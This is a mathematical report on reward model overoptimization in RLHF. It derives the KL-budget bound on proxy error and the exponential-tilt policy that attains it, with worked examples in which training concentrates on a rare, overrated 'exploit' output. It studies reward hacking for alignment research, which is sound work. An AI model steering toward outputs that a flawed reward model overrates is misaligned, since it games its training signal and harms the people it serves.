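# Exponential tilting toward proxy error: the policy that attains the KL bound, and how near proxy optimization comes to it

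## What does a KL budget limit, and which two policies are being compared?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a family of methods for fine-tuning a language model so that people prefer its answers. Asking people to judge every answer would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgments. They then adjust the language model until its answers get high scores. The score only approximates what people want, so strong optimization can produce bad answers that score well. Developers usually guard against this by limiting how far the adjusted model can move from the original, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

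*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) plotted this trade-off as two scores against the KL distance from the initial model. One score came from the proxy reward model used for optimization, and the other from a "gold" reward model that stood in for human preference. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarizes the pattern as gold reward growing at first like the square root of the KL distance, then falling past some point.

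A known inequality gives the exact limit on how much the proxy's error can grow within a given KL distance. The policy that reaches this limit differs from the one ordinary training is meant to produce.

### Policies, rewards and error

A policy is a probability distribution over outputs, where an output y is a complete response to a prompt. One prompt stays fixed throughout. The reference policy π₀ is the distribution before optimization. The true reward r(y) is what the developers want, and the proxy reward or proxy score r̂(y) is what they optimize. Their difference is the proxy error:

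e(y) = r̂(y) − r(y)

Positive error means that the proxy overrates the output. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses the same definition but cautions that it makes sense only when the two rewards share a scale, since changing the proxy's units or offset changes the error. Changing the offset adds the same constant to every score, so it does not affect excess error, which is the expected error under a policy minus the expected error under π₀.

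A small example will carry most of the calculations. The reference policy produces four kinds of output.

| Output | Probability under π₀ | True reward r | Error e | Proxy score r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, good | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C, overrated | 0.09 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D, exploit | 0.01 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean under π₀ | | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.41 |

The proxy is exactly right on nine outputs in ten. It wrongly scores C as a good answer, and it gives its highest score to D, the only kind of output that does harm. D accounts for a quarter of the mean error, but it is rare enough that a modest sample from π₀ could miss it. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of failure, in which an automated judge matches the true reward on typical outputs but overrates a few rare ones, and training then concentrates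 on them.

### High error and low true reward are different things

Since r = r̂ − e, the change in expected true reward equals the gain in proxy score minus the excess error. True reward falls only when the excess error is larger than the proxy gain.

Two changes to the example both raise the expected error, but only the second lowers the true reward. The first starts from π₀ and moves 0.2 of probability away from A, half to B and half to C. This raises the expected score by 0.2, the error by 0.1 and the true reward by 0.1. The second also starts from π₀, but moves 0.1 of probability from A to D. The expected score again rises by 0.2, but the error rises by 0.3 and the true reward falls by 0.1.

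Larger amounts of error can also come with a net improvement. Wahi computes an example with five outputs in which a proxy overrates two rare, poor ones. As optimization against that proxy gets stronger, true reward rises from 0.31 to a peak of about 0.67, then falls to 0.40 at the strongest setting. True reward is still higher there than at the start, although the proxy's average overrating has grown from roughly zero to about 0.53. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more extreme version. If error and true reward are independent under π₀, neither has a heavy upper tail, and true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises expected true reward without bound, even though the error rises too.

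So an upper bound on error does not guarantee a minimum true reward. Wahi distinguishes three quantities: the largest gap between proxy and true reward that any allowed policy could have, the gap that optimizing the proxy produces, and the largest fall in true reward during that optimization. This report compares the first two.

### KL divergence and the ceiling it sets

The KL divergence of a policy π from the reference is

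KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln( π(y)/π₀(y) )

The KL divergence of π from π₀ is the average, over the outputs π produces, of the logarithm of the factor by which π has changed each output's probability relative to π₀. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero only when the two policies agree, and infinite if π produces an output that π₀ never does.

Suppose a policy produces the exploit D 10% of the time instead of 1%, and shrinks the probabilities of A, B and C in proportion. D's probability is multiplied by 10 and each of the others by 0.909, so the divergence is 0.1 × ln 10 + 0.9 × ln 0.909, or 0.230 − 0.086 = 0.144 nats. A policy that always produced D would have a divergence of ln 100, about 4.6 nats.

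Best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from π₀ and keeps the one with the highest score, helps put these sizes in context. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves under mild conditions that its KL divergence from π₀ is at most ln n − (n−1)/n. The bound is 0.19 nats for the best of two and 3.6 nats for the best of a hundred. A budget that looks very small can therefore allow a rare exploit to become ten times as frequent.

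The KL budget K is the largest divergence a policy is allowed. What it limits is the excess error, through the change-of-measure bound. For every number λ above zero,

E_π[e] − E_π₀[e] ≤ ( K + Λ(λ) ) / λ

where Λ(λ) = ln E_π₀[ exp( λ(e − E_π₀[e]) ) ]. The function Λ is the log moment-generating function of the centred error. It depends only on how the error is spread under the reference policy, and large errors count heavily in it even when they are rare. In words, excess error cannot exceed the budget plus this measure of spread, both divided by λ.

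We can choose λ to make the bound as tight as possible. In the example with a budget of 0.144 nats, the right-hand side is 0.51 at λ = 0.3, because dividing by a small number inflates the budget term, and 1.40 at λ = 3, because D dominates Λ. Its lowest value is 0.30, near λ = 0.78. The policy that made D ten times as likely has an excess error of 0.26, fairly close to this bound.

Gourgoulias, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2017), in *How biased is your model?*, state the bound for any numerical quantity, not just rewards, and any pair of probability models. They wanted to know how wrong a prediction can be when it is computed from an approximate model. They trace the inequality to the Donsker–Varadhan variational principle, which expresses KL divergence as a maximum over functions. Wahi uses a cruder bound, M√(K/2), which needs only the range M of the error. In the example M is 3, and this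 bound gives 0.81 instead of 0.30. It is larger because it doesn't depend on how often each error occurs, and an error of 3 occurs only once in a hundred outputs.

The bound sets a limit only if Λ(λ) is finite for some positive λ. Error with this property is called light-tailed, and error for which Λ(λ) is infinite at every positive λ is called heavy-tailed. With four outputs, Λ(λ) is always finite.

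Gourgoulias and colleagues also show that this ceiling cannot be lowered, at least up to a certain budget, because one policy, an exponential tilt of π₀, reaches it. Tilting π₀ in a function f with strength λ means multiplying each probability π₀(y) by exp(λf(y)) and dividing by the total so that the results sum to one. The worst-case policy tilts π₀ in the error e, with λ chosen so that the policy's KL divergence from π₀ equals the budget. It serves only as a point of comparison, because constructing it requires the true reward of every output, and anyone who had those rewards would not need a proxy.

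### What training aims at

Developers usually write the limit on KL as a penalty. Training seeks the policy that maximizes

E_π[r̂] − β KL(π‖π₀)

where β sets the price of moving away from the reference. The maximizer has a closed form:

π_β(y) = π₀(y) exp( r̂(y)/β ) / Z

with Z the total that makes the probabilities sum to one. This policy, the proxy optimum, is again an exponential tilt of π₀. Its function is the proxy score and its strength is θ = 1/β. Every extra point of score multiplies an output's odds by exp(1/β).

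The reason takes two lines. Solving the closed form for the score gives r̂(y) = β ln(π_β(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Putting that into the objective turns it, for any policy π, into

β ln Z − β KL(π‖π_β)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π is π_β. So π_β is the unique maximizer, and every other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its KL divergence from π_β, as Zhang (2026) states in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*. The argument needs only a finite Z and the fact that KL divergence cannot be negative, a point that Dymetman (2026) builds on in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*. Dymetman also notes that physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution, that control theorists derived it in the 2000s, and that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

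A KL penalty and a KL budget lead to the same family of policies. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains that maximizing the expected score subject to KL(π‖π₀) ≤ K is a convex problem, and β is the Lagrange multiplier for its constraint. Lowering β therefore traces out the highest expected score at each budget, so we can compare the proxy optimum with the worst-case policy at equal KL.

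The closed form describes the goal of training, but actual runs can miss it. Developers cannot compute the KL divergence between two distributions over whole responses, because there are too many possible responses, so they estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that a common way of estimating it, used in the popular training algorithm GRPO, gives biased gradients and so does not optimize the intended objective. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet et al., 2026) observes that some recent methods drop the KL penalty altogether. Without the penalty, the optimal policy is degenerate, and in the example it would produce D every time.

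### Two tilts of one reference

Both policies start from π₀ and multiply its probabilities by an exponential factor. They differ in what goes into the exponent.

| Output | Factor in the worst-case policy | Factor in the proxy optimum |
|---|---|---|
| A, plain | 1 | 1 |
| B, good | 1 | exp(θ) |
| C, overrated | exp(λ) | exp(θ) |
| D, exploit | exp(3λ) | exp(2θ) |

The two policies differ most clearly in the row for B. The worst-case policy treats good answers the same as plain ones, since neither carries any error. The proxy optimum uses part of its KL budget to make good answers more common, which adds no error.

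B and C have the same score, so the proxy optimum raises both their probabilities by the same factor. The worst-case policy can favor C over B, but a tilt in the score always leaves their ratio unchanged. The proxy optimum's expected error therefore depends on the errors of individual outputs only through the conditional mean error, g(s) = E₀[e | r̂ = s], which is the average error under π₀ of the outputs with score s. In the example, g(0) = 0, g(1) = 0.09/0.39 ≈ 0.23, and g(2) = 3.

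How much this matters depends on the proxy. At one extreme, the true reward is the same for every output. Error and proxy score then differ only by a constant, so the two tilts coincide and training on the proxy pushes the policy toward the worst case. At the other extreme, the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, so the error is the same for every output and no policy can raise the expected error. Optimizing a proxy can even lower the expected error, as happens when the proxy gives every output half its true reward.

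The share of the worst case measures where a real proxy falls in this range. It is the excess error of the proxy optimum divided by the excess error of the worst-case policy at the same KL. It cannot exceed 1, and it is negative when optimizing the proxy lowers the error. The change-of-measure bound gives the denominator. The numerator depends on how error and score are related under the reference policy, so it can differ widely between two proxies with the same distribution of error.

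## Why does reweighting by the error attain the bound?

The change-of-measure bound holds for every policy within the budget, but it could still be much higher than any of them can reach. A short calculation proves the bound, shows that the policy tilted toward the error attains it, and gives exactly how far every other policy falls short.

### The identity

Let π_λ be the tilt of π₀ in the error with strength λ above zero, and write Δ(π) for the excess error of a policy π. The logarithm of the ratio of π_λ to π₀ is a straight-line function of the error, and measuring the error from its mean under π₀ makes Λ(λ) the normalizing term:

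ln( π_λ(y)/π₀(y) ) = λ(e(y) − E_π₀[e]) − Λ(λ)

Now take any policy π with a finite KL divergence from π₀. For each output, ln(π/π_λ) equals ln(π/π₀) minus ln(π_λ/π₀). Average all three over the outputs that π produces. The first becomes KL(π‖π_λ), the second becomes KL(π‖π₀), and the third becomes λΔ(π) − Λ(λ). So

KL(π‖π_λ) = KL(π‖π₀) − λΔ(π) + Λ(λ)

This equation is exact for every such policy and every λ at which Λ(λ) is finite. Its left side cannot be negative, so λΔ(π) is at most KL(π‖π₀) + Λ(λ). Since KL(π‖π₀) is at most K, dividing by λ gives the change-of-measure bound.

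Solving the identity for the excess error shows what the inequality throws away:

Δ(π) = ( KL(π‖π₀) + Λ(λ) ) / λ − KL(π‖π_λ) / λ

The first term is the bound for a policy with that KL divergence. The second is the slack, the amount by which the policy falls short of the bound. The slack is zero only when π is the tilted policy π_λ, so only π_λ attains the bound.

*Path-Space Information Bounds for Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis of Stochastic Dynamics* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2015) proves the general inequality by splitting the logarithm in the same way. The argument that π_β maximizes the training objective also used this algebra, with the proxy score in place of the error. The worst-case policy is therefore the one that would maximize the KL-penalized training objective if the reward model scored each output by its error and β were 1/λ.

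Keeping the slack is also useful in learning theory, where the usual bounds limit regret, which is a learner's loss beyond that of the best fixed choice. *Information from coincidences* (2026) applies the exact equality there, and the extra term explains why realistic regret is far below the worst-case bounds. The analogous question for a proxy reward is how large KL(π_β‖π_λ) is.

### How far other policies fall short

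The slack measures the distance from a bound. To turn it into a distance from the worst-case policy, apply the last formula to π_λ itself, where the slack is zero, and subtract the formula for π:

Δ(π_λ) − Δ(π) = ( KL(π_λ‖π₀) − KL(π‖π₀) ) / λ + KL(π‖π_λ) / λ

When λ is chosen so that KL(π_λ‖π₀) = K, both terms on the right are nonnegative for any policy within the budget, so no such policy has more excess error than π_λ. The first term is the error lost by using less than the full KL budget, and the second is the error lost by changing π₀ in ways that don't maximize error. If the two policies have the same KL divergence from π₀, only the second term remains, and the slack equals the difference between their excess errors.

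*Variations on the Expectation Due to Changes in the Probability Measure* (Perlaza and Bisson, 2025) proves this formula for the mean of any function and derives the optimality of the tilt from it in the same way.

The policy that produces the exploit D ten times as often as π₀ is a good test because the first term vanishes at a budget of 0.144 nats. This policy has an excess error of 0.262, while the worst-case policy at that budget has λ ≈ 0.775 and an excess error of 0.299, so the shortfall is 0.037. Computing KL(π‖π_λ) directly from the four probabilities gives 0.029 nats, and dividing that by λ gives the same shortfall of 0.037.

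The other policy uses too much of its KL budget on the exploit D. It produces D 10% of the time and cuts the overrated answers C from 9% to 8%, while the worst-case policy produces D only 8.5% of the time but raises C to 16%. Increasing D's already inflated probability further takes a lot of KL divergence, and raising C adds error with less.

By the same formula, the proxy optimum π_β falls short of the worst case Δ(π_λ) at equal KL by KL(π_β‖π_λ)/λ. It therefore attains a fraction 1 − KL(π_β‖π_λ)/(λΔ(π_λ)) of the worst case.

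### How the budget fixes the strength of the tilt

So far λ has been whatever value makes the tilt use up the budget. To find it, start from the derivative of the log moment-generating function:

Λ′(λ) = E_π₀[ (e − E_π₀[e]) exp( λ(e − E_π₀[e]) ) ] / E_π₀[ exp( λ(e − E_π₀[e]) ) ]

The right side is the average of the centred error with each output weighted by its tilted probability. In other words, Λ′(λ) is the excess error of π_λ. Putting π = π_λ into the identity makes its left side zero, which leaves

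K = λΛ′(λ) − Λ(λ)

This equation determines the tilt strength λ from the budget, and the worst-case excess error is then Λ′(λ). Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, derives the same two equations for small budgets.

There is at most one solution. The derivative of λΛ′(λ) − Λ(λ) is λΛ″(λ), and Λ″(λ) is the variance of the error under π_λ, a relation that *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) records for tilts in any score. Unless the error is constant, the variance is positive. The KL divergence of the tilt then starts at zero and rises steadily with λ, so it passes each budget only once. (Whether it reaches a given budget at all depends on the distribution of the error.)

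The same equation picks out the tightest version of the change-of-measure bound. The derivative of (K + Λ(λ))/λ with respect to λ is

( λΛ′(λ) − Λ(λ) − K ) / λ²

This is negative while the tilt's KL divergence is below K and positive once it is above. The bound is therefore lowest where the divergence equals K, and substituting the budget equation gives its value there as Λ′(λ). That is why the lowest value of the bound in the example was near 0.30, the worst-case policy's excess error. *Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* (2026) also uses the inequality to limit the worst-case mean from above and the tilts to show that a distribution reaches that limit.

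At any other λ the bound still holds, but no policy within the budget can reach it. For example, none can reach the 0.51 found earlier at λ = 0.3. Equality at that λ would require the tilt of strength 0.3, but its KL divergence is only 0.011 nats, far less than the 0.144 the bound allows.

### What one more nat buys

When λ increases by a small amount dλ, the worst-case excess error grows by Λ″(λ)dλ and the KL divergence grows by λΛ″(λ)dλ. The marginal increase in worst-case excess error per unit of KL budget is therefore 1/λ. In the example, raising the budget from 0.144 to 0.154 nats adds about 0.01/0.775, or 0.013, to the worst-case excess error.

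λ rises with the budget, so the rate falls, from 3.3 units of error per nat at a budget of 0.011 nats to 1.3 at 0.144. The first small departures from π₀ can therefore have the largest effect per nat of KL divergence.

The rate also explains the division by λ in the shortfall formula. KL(π‖π_λ) is an amount of divergence, and 1/λ converts it into error.

Lagrange multipliers give the same answer by a more familiar route. Maximize the expected error, attach a multiplier α to the KL constraint and a multiplier ν to the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero:

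e(y) − α( ln( π(y)/π₀(y) ) + 1 ) − ν = 0

So ln(π/π₀) equals e/α plus a constant, which is a tilt in the error with strength λ = 1/α. The multiplier α is the rate at which the optimal value rises as the constraint is loosened, so that rate is 1/λ.

Suppose we move a tiny amount of probability from one output to another. The expected error changes in proportion to the difference between their errors, and the KL divergence changes in proportion to the difference between their log ratios ln(π/π₀). At the optimum, the ratio of the two changes must be the same for every such move. Otherwise, the policy could combine two moves to raise the expected error without increasing the KL divergence. The log ratio must therefore be a straight-line function of the error.

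The exponential comes from the logarithm in KL(π‖π₀), the direction of KL that developers penalize. If the budget instead limits KL(π₀‖π), the same calculation makes π(y)/π₀(y) inversely proportional to a constant minus e(y), so the worst case is no longer an exponential tilt.

Setting the derivative to zero only gives a candidate, and proving that it is the maximum takes a further argument. Lam rewrites the problem in terms of the ratio π/π₀ and applies a general theorem on sufficient conditions for an optimum. The identity avoids that step because it compares π_λ with every other policy at once.

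### Where the result comes from

J. Willard Gibbs had the essential result in 1902, in two forms. He studied how large collections of physical systems are distributed over their possible states, and worked with the logarithm of the probability density. One theorem adds an arbitrary function F of the state to this logarithm. The average of the sum is smallest when the sum is the same in every state, which makes the density proportional to exp(−F). With F = −λe, this means that the error tilt maximizes expected error minus a KL penalty.

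By the other theorem, a distribution whose log density is a linear function of F has a lower average log density than any other distribution with the same average F. Gibbs defined density relative to volume in the space of states, whereas the KL divergence of a policy is defined with density relative to π₀.

The name most often attached to the inequality comes from Donsker and Varadhan (1975), in *Asymptotic evaluation of certain Markov process expectations for large time. I. II*. Their formula turns the problem round. Gibbs fixed a function and varied the distribution. Donsker and Varadhan fixed two distributions and varied the function f, and showed that

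KL(π‖π₀) = the largest value of E_π[f] − ln E_π₀[exp(f)]

The maximum occurs when f equals ln(π/π₀) up to a constant. Setting f = λ(e − E_π₀[e]) gives a value that cannot exceed this maximum, which recovers the change-of-measure bound. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) notes that "change of measure" normally refers to the inequality at a distribution other than the optimal one, where the slack is not zero.

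In the same year Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, gave the result a geometric form. The central problem there is to find, within a set of distributions, the one with the smallest KL divergence from a given reference. Csiszar called the answer a projection and worked without Lagrange multipliers, starting from the split of the logarithm used above. When the set consists of all distributions with a given mean for some function, a member of the set that is an exponential tilt in that function is the projection. Every other member π then satisfies

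KL(π‖π₀) = KL(π‖π_λ) + KL(π_λ‖π₀)

This follows from the identity, because π and π_λ now have the same excess error and the shortfall on the left of the earlier formula is zero. Csiszar compared the result to Pythagoras' theorem, with KL divergence in place of squared distance.

For proxy error, this means that the worst-case policy also has the smallest KL divergence of any policy that reaches its level of error. The policy that made D ten times as common had an excess error of 0.262 at a KL divergence of 0.144 nats. Tilting by the error produces the same excess error at 0.117 nats.

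Csiszar treated the minimization problem as already known, crediting Kullback with showing its importance in statistics and pointing to Sanov's work on the probabilities of rare events and Jaynes's on maximizing entropy in physics. Perlaza and Bisson trace the explicit formula for a difference between two means to recent work on machine learning, but the algebra behind it was already in Csiszar's paper.

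The smallest KL divergence that produces an excess error of x is the largest value of λx − Λ(λ) over λ, called the convex conjugate of Λ. Inverting this function gives the worst-case error for a given limit on the KL divergence. *Information on trajectories* (2026) states the bound in this inverted form and allows Λ to be replaced by any convex function that lies above it. The resulting bound is looser but still valid, so the substitution is useful when Λ is hard to estimate. Gourgoulias and colleagues use the same substitution because estimating an average of exponentials reliably can take a lot of data.

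### The worst-case model in other fields

Engineers and economists reached the same policy by asking what happens if their model is wrong. In Lam's setting, an analyst has a baseline model of a random process and wants to estimate a quantity, such as how long the hundredth customer in a queue will wait. The true process may differ from the baseline in unknown ways, so Lam looks for the quantity's largest expected value among all models within a given KL divergence of the baseline. When the quantity depends on a single random draw, the exponential tilt attains this maximum. Lam cites earlier uses of KL neighborhoods in control theory, economics, finance and dynamic pricing.

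Uncertainty quantification includes the study of how wrong an approximate model's predictions can be. Dupuis and colleagues apply the inequality to problems in this field, including networks of biochemical reactions with many uncertain parameters.

Robust optimization adds a decision to the problem by choosing the action that does best under the least favorable distribution in some set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) survey these methods in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* and trace them to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Sets built around a reference distribution came into use much later, partly because very different distributions can share the same mean and variance. Kuhn et al. call the inner task of finding the least favorable distribution "nature's subproblem". This is the search for the worst-case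 policy when the reference is π₀, a KL budget bounds the set and the loss is proxy error.

Zou, Perlaza and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to machine learning in *Generalization Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms via the Worst-Case Data-Generating Probability Measure*. For a fixed trained model, they find the data distribution within a KL budget that gives the highest expected loss. This distribution is an exponential tilt in the loss, and they too derive the exact difference in expected loss between it and any other distribution.

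Robust optimization usually guards against the worst case because the true distribution is unknown, even though there may be nothing pushing that distribution toward the worst case. When the result is applied to reward models, fine-tuning moves the policy away from π₀ by design, but the optimizer follows the proxy score rather than the error.

The other difference is that the proof of attainment lets π be any distribution over outputs, while a language model can represent only some of them. If the model cannot represent the tilt, the bound still holds but may not be attainable. Lam faces a similar difficulty with sequences of random draws that must be independent and identically distributed. Tilting the whole sequence by its total cost generally violates this requirement, and imposing the requirement makes the optimization problem non-convex.

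## When does a worst-case policy exist, and how much error does it reach?

If some tilt of π₀ in the error has a KL divergence equal to the budget, that tilt is the worst-case policy. Gourgoulias and colleagues prove that such a tilt exists for every budget below some threshold, possibly infinite, if Λ(λ) is finite for every λ in some interval around zero. In the second part of their theorem, they conclude that if the threshold is finite, the error has an upper limit, and the highest expected error equals that limit for every budget above the threshold. This conclusion is false for some unbounded errors.

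The worst-case policy's error depends on how the error is distributed under π₀, and above all on how quickly large errors become rare.

### Gaussian, rare and exponential errors

If the error has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, then Λ(λ) = σ²λ²/2. Tilting shifts the whole bell curve upward by λσ² and leaves its width alone. The KL divergence of the tilt is also σ²λ²/2, so a budget of K gives λ = √(2K)/σ and

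worst-case excess error = σ√(2K)

Tilting by half a nat of KL divergence raises the expected error by one standard deviation, 2 nats by two, and 8 nats by four. A tilt exists for every KL budget, but each additional standard deviation requires more KL divergence than the one before.

Wahi's cruder bound, M√(K/2), is this formula with σ = M/2, the largest standard deviation that an error with range M can have. Hoeffding's lemma shows that Λ for such an error never exceeds its value for a Gaussian error with that standard deviation.

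Rare errors behave differently. Suppose the error is 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. A policy that makes the error with probability q, and changes nothing else, has a KL divergence of

q ln(q/0.01) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.99)

Raising q to 0.5 takes 1.61 nats, and raising it to 0.9 takes 3.82. A policy that always makes the error has a divergence of ln 100, or 4.61 nats. No policy can have a higher expected error, so the worst-case excess error stays at 0.99 for every larger budget. The tilts can get arbitrarily close to this policy but never reach it, because multiplying by a finite factor always leaves some probability on the other outputs.

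*Measuring Model Risk* (2013), a paper on the lowest expected payoff of a financial portfolio within a KL budget, gives the general rule. If the largest possible error has total probability p under π₀, the worst case stops growing at a budget of −ln p, where the policy is π₀ restricted to the outputs with that error. In the example with four outputs, only the exploit D has the largest error and its probability is 0.01, so the worst case again levels off at a budget of 4.61 nats. This levelling off requires the largest error to have positive probability, so an upper limit on the error is not enough. If the error is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under π₀, the top value has probability zero, so every budget has a tilt, and the expected error approaches 1 as the budget grows.

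Now let the error have an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that it exceeds t with probability exp(−t). Its tilts are exponential too. Strength λ gives a mean of m = 1/(1 − λ), and the KL divergence needed for a mean of m is

K = m − 1 − ln m

Reaching m = 2 takes 0.31 nats, m = 3 takes 0.90, and m = 10 takes 6.70. The excess error is m − 1, which equals K + ln m, so it grows slightly faster than the budget K. Error increases with the budget at a rate of 1/λ. In the Gaussian case this rate falls toward zero because λ grows without limit, but with exponential error λ stays below 1, so one more nat always adds more than one unit of error.

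### What the variance predicts at small budgets

Different errors have similar worst cases when the budget is small. Lam proves that, for light-tailed error that is not constant,

worst-case excess error = σ√(2K) + κ₃K/(3σ²) + terms of order K^(3/2)

Here σ² is the variance of the error under π₀ and κ₃ is its third central moment, the average cubed distance from the mean, which is positive when the extreme errors lie mostly on the high side. (Lam assumes that the moment-generating function is finite on both sides of zero, which rules out heavy tails in either direction.)

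To derive the expansion, start from Λ(λ) ≈ σ²λ²/2 + κ₃λ³/6, which holds near zero. The budget equation K = λΛ′(λ) − Λ(λ) becomes K ≈ σ²λ²/2 + κ₃λ³/3. Solving this for λ gives

λ ≈ √(2K)/σ − 2κ₃K/(3σ⁴)

and substituting that into Λ′(λ) ≈ σ²λ + κ₃λ²/2 gives the result. The leading term is the Gaussian formula. For Gaussian error κ₃ is zero and the formula is exact at any budget.

Exponentially distributed error with mean 1 has σ = 1 and κ₃ = 2. At 0.90 nats, the two terms of the expansion are 1.34 and 0.60, which sum to 1.94. The exact excess error is 2, so the leading term alone misses a third of it. In the four-output example at 0.144 nats, the expansion gives 0.31 and the exact value is 0.30.

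The expansion is less accurate for the rare error. At 1.61 nats it gives 0.71, while the true worst case is 0.49. At 4.61 nats it gives 1.81, which is impossible for an error that never exceeds 1. The expansion is therefore an approximation, not a bound, and can be too high or too low.

Measuring excess error in standard deviations puts the three distributions on a common scale.

| KL budget (nats) | Gaussian | Exponential | Rare, probability 0.01 |
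|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 7.1 | 9.9 |

The variance predicts all three worst cases fairly well at 0.01 nats, but it doesn't predict the factor of three by which they differ at 5 nats.

### Heavy-tailed error

If Λ(λ) is infinite at every positive λ, no tilt exists, because its normalizing sum is infinite. The change-of-measure bound then gives no limit on the error, and no limit exists. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, another distribution can have a mean as large as we like and a KL divergence from the first as small as we like.

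Their construction needs only a threshold t and a constant c. Scale up the probabilities of all outputs with error above t by a common factor, until together they have probability c/t, and scale down the rest to compensate. A probability of about c/t has then moved to outputs with error above t, so the expected error rises by roughly c or more. When t is large, the KL divergence is at most about

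(c/t) × ln( 1/π₀(e > t) )

With a heavy tail, by definition, the probability π₀(e > t) falls more slowly than any exponential. Its negative logarithm therefore grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the ratio of that logarithm to t shrinks to zero. As the threshold t rises, the divergence vanishes while the rise in error stays at c or above, for any c.

An error that exceeds t with probability t⁻³ for every t above 1 has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.87, so most samples look harmless. Setting c = 10 gives an excess error of about 15 at each threshold in the table below. The last column shows the same construction for exponential error with mean 1, where the excess error is about 10.

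| Threshold t | New probability of an error above t | KL divergence, tail t⁻³ (nats) | KL divergence, exponential error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

For exponential error, −ln π₀(e > t) is exactly t, so the divergence the construction needs settles at one nat per unit of error as the threshold t increases. For the heavier tail, the same amount of error takes less and less divergence as t increases.

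If the shifted probability falls a little more slowly, the error grows as the divergence shrinks. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. They give the region above t a probability of 1/t^0.8. As t grows, the mean rises without limit while the divergence goes to zero.

*Measuring Model Risk* had already reached the same conclusion with a different proof. The proof discards all outputs with error above some cutoff, which makes tilting possible again, and then raises the cutoff. As the cutoff rises, a weaker tilt produces the same error, and the divergence falls toward zero.

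Some policies within the budget even have infinite expected error. We can build one by taking a sequence of policies, all within the budget, whose excess errors are at least 2, 4, 8 and so on, and mixing them with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each policy adds at least 1 to the mixture's excess error, so the total is infinite. KL divergence is convex, so the mixture's divergence is at most the weighted average of the policies' divergences, and the mixture stays within the budget.

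This problem is familiar in finance. Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What's in a ball?*, prove that every KL neighborhood of a lognormal model, however small, contains models with an infinite mean, and conclude that worst-case analysis based on KL is too pessimistic for lognormal models. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) shows that every KL neighborhood of a power law contains power laws with heavier tails.

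A policy within a KL budget can have heavy-tailed error even when the reference error is light-tailed. Under a mild regularity condition, Kruse and colleagues find that a distribution has a finite KL divergence from an exponential one essentially whenever its mean is finite. With a Gaussian reference, the second moment must be finite as well. Many heavy-tailed distributions meet these conditions. When the reference error is light-tailed, though, the budget does limit the policy's mean error.

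Kwa and colleagues also prove that, with light-tailed error, a bound on KL divergence bounds the expected error, and the excess error goes to zero with the divergence. Their proof treats the extreme policy as an exponential tilt, but some light-tailed errors have no suitable tilt at larger budgets. The result still holds in those cases because it follows directly from the change-of-measure bound. Any λ > 0 at which Λ(λ) is finite gives a finite bound on the error. Since Λ(λ)/λ goes to zero as λ does, choosing a small λ and then a KL budget much smaller than λ makes this bound arbitrarily close to zero.

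### Light-tailed errors whose tilts run out

Suppose an error has density proportional to exp(−x)(1 + x)⁻³ under π₀, for x ≥ 0. Its mean is 0.354. A tilt of strength λ multiplies the density by exp(λx) and renormalizes. At λ = 1 the exponentials cancel, leaving the density 2(1 + x)⁻³. For λ > 1 the normalizing integral is infinite, so 1 is the largest possible λ.

Plain exponential error also has tilts only up to a limit of 1, but there the mean and the KL divergence go to infinity as λ approaches it. Here the last tilt has a mean of exactly 1, an excess error of 0.646 and a KL divergence of 0.483 nats. No tilt uses up a larger budget. (The power of −3 matters. With −2 the last tilt would have an infinite mean, and the tilts before it would cover every budget.)

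For a budget K above 0.483 nats, the change-of-measure bound is tightest at λ = 1, where Λ(1) = 0.163, so excess error can be at most K + 0.163. Policies can come arbitrarily close to this limit. The last tilt, at λ = 1, is heavy-tailed, so the construction of Kwa and colleagues applies to it. Moving a tiny probability beyond a distant threshold adds error while creating almost no divergence from that tilt. The divergence from π₀ then rises by about one nat for each added unit of error, which follows from the identity behind the bound. With a budget of 1 nat, the limit is 1.163, and a threshold of 1,000 gives a policy within about 0.001 of it.

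The worst case has a finite limit, but no policy reaches it. Equality in the bound at λ = 1 holds only for the last tilt, whose excess error is just 0.646. *Measuring Model Risk* proves that the limit is finite but unattained for every error whose last tilt has a finite mean, and gives it as (K + Λ(λ))/λ, where λ is the strength of the last tilt.

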